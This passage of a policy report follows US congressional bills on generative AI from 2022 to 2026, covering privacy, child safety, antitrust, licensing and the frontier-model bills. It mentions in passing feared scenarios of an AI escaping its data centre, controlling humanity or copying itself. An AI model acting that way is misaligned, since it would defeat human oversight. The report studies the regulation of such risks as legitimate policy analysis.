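A bill that covers generative AI does not always add protection. Senator Roger Wicker's PRO-SPEECH Act would stop internet platforms from blocking lawful content, unless the content interfered with how the platform works or created a privacy or security risk. Its definition of a platform includes services that answer search queries with at least one result from an unaffiliated source, and Lenhart thought generative AI tools would probably qualify. If so, developers would have to consider whether refusing certain prompts denied users access to lawful content. The definition fits a chatbot that searches the web better than one that answers only from its training, and a court might doubt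 that declining to write something blocks "access" to it. Still, a company whose chatbot refuses questions about self-harm or weapons would have reason to worry about the bill.

### Questions for any privacy bill

In her tracker for the 118th Congress, Lenhart turned this kind of reading into questions that anyone could ask about a privacy bill. She did so partly because she had not been able to review all the privacy laws that states were passing.

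- Does "personal information" include anything reasonably linkable to a person, and so include prompts? Does it include public data, which companies often scrape for training?
- Which rights and duties depend on that definition, such as disclosure, deletion, portability and security?
- Is there a duty of care that makes companies minimise and protect personal information?
- Is there a duty of loyalty that limits companies to uses people expect and that do not harm them? If so, is a company responsible for harm that results from processing a prompt, and may it train a model on forum posts without express consent?

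In her June report, Lenhart also asks whether a right to have personal data deleted would extend to a model's training data, and which company would have to delete the data if one built an application on the other's model.

Above the questions, Lenhart wrote, "This country STILL needs a comprehensive privacy law." Her analyses show a good reason to start there, since a law that sets duties for handling data can apply to a chatbot before anyone decides what kind of platform it is. But the prospects for such a law had worsened. In May 2023, Axios expected ADPPA to return soon, yet the bill was not on Lenhart's list in October, and she knew of no new general privacy bill.

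### What the 118th Congress added

Lenhart first circulated the new tracker on 3 August 2023 and last updated it on 24 October. It lists 15 reintroduced bills, and she found no major changes related to generative AI in ten of them. Some of the other changes were small. Senator Michael Bennet's Digital Platform Commission Act now mentioned "content primarily generated by algorithmic processes", but she thought it might still not cover a service in which one user talks to a chatbot. The Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act would now let companies use children's audio files only for the stated purpose and require them to delete the files immediately, which would affect training data.

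The new bills dealt with AI more directly, and many required labels. Rep. Ritchie Torres's AI Disclosure Act would require the same short disclaimer on all output from generative AI but did not define the term. Senator Pete Ricketts's watermarking bill did not define artificial intelligence, and Lenhart wondered whether it might apply to automatic lighting correction in a photograph.

The AI Labeling Act, from Schatz and Republican John Kennedy, was more detailed. It would require a clear notice on AI-generated content, and images, audio and video would also need metadata naming the tool and the date. Developers would have to contractually prohibit customers from removing the labels and cut off access for those who did. The DEEP FAKES Accountability Act of the previous Congress had instead proposed criminal penalties for people who removed labels. Lenhart considered this shift of responsibility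 to developers the most notable difference between the two bills. However, developers can cut off access only while they control it, so the requirement would do little about models that people have already downloaded.

Other bills concerned elections. The REAL Political Advertisements Act would require a notice on political advertisements containing AI-generated images or video. Lenhart saw it as a narrower version of the DEEP FAKES bill because its sponsor had fitted it into existing election law, so it left out much political content that is not advertising. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would go further and ban people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated media to influence an election or raise money. She pointed out that this bill did not cover text but did cover some AI editing of real recordings.

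Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a bill that would remove an ICS's Section 230 immunity from lawsuits and prosecutions involving its "use or provision of generative artificial intelligence". It would keep the protection for removing material in good faith. Lenhart knew of earlier exceptions to Section 230 for content that algorithms promote, but none for generative AI. The bill would settle much of the argument about liability without deciding whether a chatbot is an ICS, so the uncertainty about DSOSA and similar bills would remain.

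### "Near-term" and "existential" risks

Lenhart thought the main change in 2023 was a new division between "near-term" and "existential" risks. Near-term risks included most of what the previous Congress had worked on, such as discrimination, privacy, manipulation and market power. Existential risks, which she called "more speculative", included an artificial general intelligence that escapes its data centre or controls humanity. In *Roundup of Federal Legislative Proposals that Pertain to Generative AI: Part II*, published that August, Lenhart (2023) wrote that tools like ChatGPT and the talk around them had made lawmakers want to act on existential risks.

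She found two kinds of response. Some bills drew what she called bright lines, such as a ban on federal funding for launching nuclear weapons with an autonomous system that lacks meaningful human control. Others created commissions or ordered studies, including one on whether people could use AI to develop pathogens or chemical weapons. Lenhart called the second group a "hodgepodge" and warned Congress in her tracker against asking understaffed agencies to repeat work they had already begun. But she thought it reasonable to use such bodies to prepare for long-term threats.

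Her division is too coarse for some of these bills. The nuclear ban concerns a decision a government could make with existing technology, and the weapons study is about people misusing AI, so neither depends on a machine escaping control.

### What happened to the tracker

Lenhart had promised to do her best to keep the list current. IDDP's *Federal AI Legislation* (2023) page still lists the October 2023 version as the latest, so she probably stopped updating it then, about 14 months before the 118th Congress ended. She went to the White House in 2024.

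Other organisations tracked the same Congress differently. Steptoe, a law firm, gave each bill a short description, a subject and a forecast, such as "Possible movement" for the AI Labeling Act. American Action Forum's *AI Legislation Tracker* recorded committees, enforcement and funding. For the AI Disclosure Act, the Forum noted that omitting the disclaimer would violate the Federal Trade Commission Act, while Lenhart noted that the bill never defines the technology it regulates. The other trackers would be easier for a lobbyist deciding which bills to follow, but Lenhart's notes would be more useful to somebody redrafting a bill.

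For the 119th Congress, the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) compares definitions much as Lenhart did, but concentrates on two versions of one proposal.

### How the Kids Online Safety Act dropped chatbots

KOSA had been one of Lenhart's clearest examples of a bill that would cover chatbots. The 2022 version would have given platforms a duty of care, requiring them to take reasonable measures against harms to minors such as self-harm, eating disorders and addiction-like use. Lenhart thought this duty would affect how companies designed and tested generative AI.

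On 27 July 2023 the Senate Commerce Committee changed the definition. It removed the phrase about any online platform that connects to the internet and limited "online platform" to services that mainly provide "a community forum for user generated content". Lenhart concluded that the bill probably no longer covered generative AI tools, though it might still help with AI-generated material on social networks.

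She did not necessarily think the change was a mistake. In her August post, she argued that a standalone tool creates content but does not spread it, so rules about distribution may not suit it. Congress could instead write broad duties and let the Federal Trade Commission adapt them to different services, but she did not expect the current Supreme Court to accept that much agency discretion.

The narrower definition remains in the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), which keeps the forum test and adds that an incidental chat function does not by itself make a service an online platform. The bill also covers video games, streaming services and messaging applications. It does not define "messaging application", so somebody could argue that the term includes companion chatbots, but it more naturally describes a service that carries messages between people. According to the Congressional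 Research Service, the version that the Commerce Committee approved on 5 August 2026 still covers those types of service.

The House version excludes standalone chatbots more clearly. It covers only services whose primary purpose is sharing user-generated content and whose users can search for and follow one another. It also replaces the duty of care by requiring reasonable policies against four kinds of harm, and it omits the Senate's provisions on eating disorders, suicidal behaviour and depression. The House passed it by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026 as part of a larger package, the KIDS Act.

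Both chambers have written separate provisions for chatbots. Bernard (2026) explains in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* that one part of the KIDS Act would forbid chatbots to tell minors that they are licensed professionals. Chatbots would also have to disclose that they are not human, provide crisis hotline details and suggest a break after three hours. The bill has its own definition of a chatbot, based on conversation with consumers (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Another clause prevents the package from changing Section 230, so the package would not settle whether a chatbot is an interactive computer service.

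On the day it approved KOSA, the Senate committee also approved the CHATBOT Act, which would require parental consent for minors' accounts, and the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban advertising to minors through chatbots. All these bills needed further votes at the end of August 2026.

Naming chatbots removes much of the guesswork in Lenhart's method, but the new rules protect only minors. In *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, Liu (2026) reports that the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology and seven partner groups criticised the Senate package for this limit and wanted enforceable rules on AI transparency, discrimination and personal data for people of all ages.

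## Market power, a new regulator and the question of licensing AI

The last part of Lenhart's June 2023 analysis covers bills that would change the structure of the AI industry, whereas bills on privacy, disclosure and child safety regulate only what companies do. Generative AI tools need vast amounts of data storage and computing power, and she wrote that only a handful of American companies, namely Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rented these out. These companies also own or invest in AI tools that run on their clouds, so a start-up with a rival chatbot may have to buy its most important input from a competitor.

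The House antitrust investigation she had worked on led to a set of bipartisan bills in the 117th Congress, and she applied two of them to AI. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would forbid the largest platforms to favour their own products over those of the businesses that depend on them, if this materially harmed competition. Platforms also could not use those businesses' non-public data to compete with them. Lenhart thought courts could read the bill as outlawing situations like these:

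- Microsoft trains Bing's chatbot to answer a question about weekend video games mostly with titles from Activision Blizzard, a company Microsoft was then buying.
- Applications that use Google's Bard chatbot run twice as fast on Google's own Android operating system, by design.
- A start-up builds its AI tool on Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Amazon deliberately slows the service or uses data about the start-up's activity to compete with it.

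The AWS case fits the text best, because the bill explicitly names the misuse of customers' data. The Bing case would be the hardest to prove. A chatbot might recommend one publisher's games because they are common in its training data, so an enforcer would need Microsoft's internal records to show that the company had arranged it. All three examples depend on the bill covering these companies. Lenhart said she was assuming it did, since coverage depended partly on market value, which had been fluctuating.

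The Ending Platform Monopolies Act goes further. It would bar a very large platform from owning another line of business if that gave it the incentive and ability to disadvantage competitors. Lenhart concluded that Amazon, Google and Microsoft would probably have to separate their cloud businesses from their other businesses. The bill also covers a "beneficial interest", so a large investment in an AI developer might count. A company could perhaps comply by keeping its cloud business and giving up its AI business, since the bill would prohibit owning both. An independent cloud company could still charge high prices, but it would have less reason to favour one AI model over another.

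Lenhart also asked whether public computing would reduce the companies' power. The CREATE AI Act of 2023 would establish a National AI Research Resource to give researchers computing power, data and places to test AI. But the resource would serve universities, non-profits and federally funded bodies, so most commercial start-ups would still rent computing power from the big three.

Neither antitrust bill became law. Senators reintroduced the first, and Lenhart found no major changes related to generative AI in the new version, the U.S. Senate's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2023). She noted that the politics had shifted since Cicilline, the bill's House sponsor, left Congress, and wondered whether the "generative AI craze" would revive concern about market power, especially in cloud computing. In October 2023 she knew of no new competition bill. The reintroduced bill lapsed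 when the 118th Congress ended.

### Proposals for a new agency

Lenhart's June 2023 analysis lists three bills that would create an agency for platforms or data:

- The Digital Platform Commission Act would create a commission to oversee online services that connect users with one another or with sellers.
- The Data Protection Act would create an agency under a single director. It counts the systematic, large-scale processing of public data as a high-risk practice, which describes how developers gather much of their training material.
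- The Online Privacy Act would create a Digital Privacy Agency, also under a director, and forbid discriminatory uses of personal data in offering jobs, credit or housing. Its definition of personal information leaves out public data.

Lenhart highlighted that these proposals would let the agencies hire technical staff and make rules by "notice and comment", in which an agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues a binding version. She thought that without such capacity, industry and the market alone might decide how the technology developed. Congress can hardly do this work itself if its aides don't have time to check one company's claim about one provision.

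Lenhart worried mainly that a new agency would overlap with existing ones. The FDA already oversees AI in medical devices, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration oversees driver assistance, and the FTC pursues deceptive business practices. She asked what a new agency would take over from them, how they would share information, and what would happen to their specialist knowledge. She also asked whether a commission or a department under a secretary would work better, and whether the agency should focus on high-risk platforms. She warned that the laws an agency enforces limit what it can achieve.

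The Digital Platform Commission Act would create a five-member commission, advised by a "Code Council" of technical experts and representatives of industry and civil society, according to Executive Gov. The Lobby News reports that the commission and other agencies would have to consult each other when they investigated or regulated platforms' effects on matters such as competition. This would reduce duplicated work, but it would not determine which agency prevails when two disagree.

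By the summer of 2023, the discussion had turned to agencies that could license AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked a Senate subcommittee in May for an agency that would license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities". In their framework, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an independent body to license both sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. They also called for a database of serious incidents, limits on exporting advanced models to rival countries, and a right to human review of critical decisions. The two senators kept working together on AI, and Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that they pressed congressional leaders that September for a vote on a bill of theirs.

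### The Warren–Graham licence

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act on 27 July 2023. A week later, in *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*, Lenhart (2023) called it the first outline for an "FDA for AI". The 158-page bill would create a commission to regulate platforms, which would include an Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms. The licensing provisions are in Title VI, as their section numbers show. Lenhart's tracker mistakenly places the office in Title IV, which contains the privacy rules.

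A service would count as a platform if it let users post or interact with content, helped people trade goods and services, or answered queries that "access or display a large volume of information". Lenhart thought the last test would probably cover generative AI tools. Only "dominant" platforms, those above certain thresholds for monthly users and annual sales, would need a licence. Each year, the chief executive, chief financial officer and chief information officer would jointly certify that the company was following the bill's rules. The office could revoke the licence if the company had engaged in "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct", caused harm and not acted to correct it.

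This differs from the FDA's approval of drugs because the bill would license companies rather than products, and only after they had grown large. Lenhart describes no requirement for anyone to approve a new model before its release. Revoking a company's licence would also be a drastic penalty if its service had many millions of users, so companies might doubt that the office would ever do it.

The rules behind the yearly certificate combine much of what earlier bills proposed separately. Platforms would have to notify users of moderation decisions and let them appeal, which Lenhart thought might mean telling a user when a chatbot blocks a prompt. Google could not require customers to buy a bundle of cloud services to use its language model. Google, Amazon and Microsoft might have to spin off their cloud businesses, on the principle that a company should not compete with the businesses that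 rent its services.

Smaller companies would not need a licence but would still have to follow the privacy title, which has no size threshold. It forbids designing a service in ways likely to cause physical, economic or psychological injury, damage to reputation, or discrimination, and requires companies to reduce heightened risks of harm. Lenhart thought these duties implied the risk assessments that many AI policy advocates wanted, though the bill does not state this explicitly.

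She found three gaps in the bill. It would not require platforms to publish details of their training data or give outside researchers access to data, although the commission's staff would have sweeping powers to investigate. It was unclear whether the privacy rules would bind non-profits, which matters because some open-source AI developers are non-profits. The bill defines covered companies partly by whether the FTC Act applies to them, and the FTC has only limited authority over non-profits. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act avoided this problem by naming non-profits explicitly.

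The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2023) says the commission would share enforcement with the FTC and the Justice Department. This only partly answers Lenhart's question about existing agencies, since three bodies could pursue the same company. Groups including Public Citizen, Common Sense Media and the Center for American Progress endorsed the bill. LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) records the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and Congress Docket's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) lists no later action. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended.

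### Licensing by size or by risk

Many supporters of licensing prefer to base it on risk rather than size, partly because user numbers and sales are awkward measures while AI business models are still changing. Under a risk-based scheme, Congress would identify dangerous uses, such as hiring decisions or facial recognition, and require approval for any tool involved in them.

A company with 20 employees that sells software that rejects job applicants would need no licence under the Warren–Graham bill, though the duty of care would apply. Under a risk-based scheme, it would need approval before selling anything, and the cost might keep it out of the market. This is the usual objection to risk-based licensing, and the loss of such small companies would leave large ones with fewer competitors.

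Lenhart wrote that the lack of risk categories in the Warren–Graham bill "makes my eyebrows furrow", but she acknowledged that it addressed the competition problem by licensing only dominant platforms and forbidding them to abuse their position. She also wrote, "I have not decided where I come down on licensing." Her own health problems made her grateful that drugs and medical devices need approval, but she thought online platforms differed from earlier products because they have endless combinations of uses and keep changing. She thought assessing them would take expertise from across the government.

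### The "FDA for AI" project

Lenhart then joined a project on this question as a visiting policy research fellow at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies. She worked with an advisory council of five that included Amy Kapczynski, who has written about how the FDA generates knowledge, and Christopher Morten, a scholar of researcher access. Lenhart wrote the institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) with Sarah Myers West, contributing in the autumn of 2023 and the following winter.

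The AI Now Institute brought together former officials, academics, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists for a short, facilitated discussion of whether AI needs its own FDA. It asked them for the best answers they could find, without limiting them to what Congress might soon pass. An interim memo with ten findings followed, then the full report in August 2024. The institute says the group did not always agree and that nobody should attribute a finding to any one participant. It also declined to say whether the country needs a new agency, so Lenhart's authorship does not show that she had come to support one.

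According to the report, regulation is strongest when a product needs approval before sale. A drug company must convince the FDA that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, so the company bears the burden of proof and has a strong incentive to cooperate. FDA staff and the company agree on "end points", the outcomes that a trial will measure. Once the drug is on sale, the agency has considerably less power.

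This approach suits a particular application, such as a hiring tool, better than the general-purpose model it is built on, because nobody can list all of that model's uses in advance. For general-purpose models, the report suggests looking at how financial regulators handle systemic risk. It recommends that, at a minimum, developers document their models and training data so that others can evaluate the products built on them. The Warren–Graham bill did not require developers to make such documentation public.

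The institute also thinks AI policy focuses too much on harm and too little on whether products work. Regulators cannot weigh risks against benefits without evidence of the benefits. Red teaming looks for weaknesses but does not show that a system works, and developers of general-purpose models seldom make claims specific enough to test.

The FDA produces information as well as safety. Because companies had to study their drugs to get them approved, the whole field learned more over time about how drugs work. Since 2007 the law has also required the agency and the companies to publish some of their data and analysis. The report argues that requiring documentation alone would be a large improvement for AI. The documentation would need to help the people an employer or a bank uses AI on, as well as the organisation that bought it.

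The FDA's history also fits Lenhart's theory that technology laws need a catalysing event. Congress required proof of safety in 1938 after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people, and proof of effectiveness in 1962 after thalidomide caused severe birth defects. But copying the agency would be expensive. The FDA's budget was $7.2 billion in 2024, while the FTC's was $430 million in 2023. The FDA also relies partly on fees from the companies it reviews, which the report describes as a serious weakness.

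### Objections to licensing

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two opponents whom the AI Now Institute quotes, call AI licensing and related proposals a recipe for "technological stagnation" that would threaten American leadership. Their prediction is hard to test in advance, but the drug industry gives it some support. West and her colleague Amba Kak, in their introduction to the report, call the FDA a clear example of how regulatory hurdles can hinder competition. They also ask whether the kind of licensing Microsoft had lobbied for would favour companies already in the market. Requiring licences only from the largest companies, as Warren and Graham proposed, answers much of this objection.

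Other sceptics want more regulation but doubt that licences would provide it. According to the AI Now Institute's summary, they worry that approval could become "check-box certification" and would prefer to strengthen enforcement within each sector. This is a good argument against relying on yearly certificates from executives, who can sign a form without learning much about their systems, but a weaker one against a regime with independent tests.

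Lenhart's 2026 memo shifts the emphasis to another feature of the FDA, its patient representatives. A similar role could work with or without AI licensing, so the memo does not settle the question of licensing, which she left open in her 2023 article.

### The frontier AI bills of late 2026

Congress returned to these questions in 2026, mainly for the most capable, or "frontier", models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft from Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte that would have overridden state laws for three years. In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan as a cosponsor. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists duties that would vary with a developer's size, including independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic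 risk. The bill would also have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules.

Many advocacy groups wanted something stronger. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including Public Citizen and Common Sense Media, asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further. They cited that summer's AI incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. In November, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) announced another proposal, a bipartisan outline from Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer that became the SAFE AI Act.

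*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills that existed by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Distinctive features |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
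| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Trahan sponsored the FRONTIER Act, but that does not make it Lenhart's work, since Lenhart left Trahan's office in early 2023. The questions Lenhart asked that year are still useful for comparing the bills. All three would put the regulator inside an executive department, under a secretary, whereas Warren and Graham wanted a separate commission. Concentrating on frontier models should reduce overlap with the FDA and other specialist agencies, and it leaves those agencies to deal with most everyday uses, such as hiring.

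The meaning of "risk-based" has also changed. Lenhart earlier used the term for rules triggered by a particular use, however small the company. Ripon Advance applies it to the July version of the FRONTIER Act, whose duties depended on the developer's size and concerned catastrophic risks. By Lenhart's definition, that bill was closer to size-based.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to an FDA for AI because it would require approval before release. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. But the Act would require approval for general-purpose models, which the AI Now Institute thought least suited to FDA-style review. This is less of a problem if the regulator tests only for a few specific dangers, such as a model's ability to copy itself, as Altman suggested in 2023. However, a model could pass those tests and still be useless or discriminatory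 as a hiring tool.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Trahan had taken the opposite position in her June draft. Lenhart's 2023 questions were about overlap among federal agencies, so they don't show whether she thinks federal law should override stronger state laws.

Before these bills appeared, committees had cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). None of the three frontier bills had become law by 4 December, and any not passed before the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.
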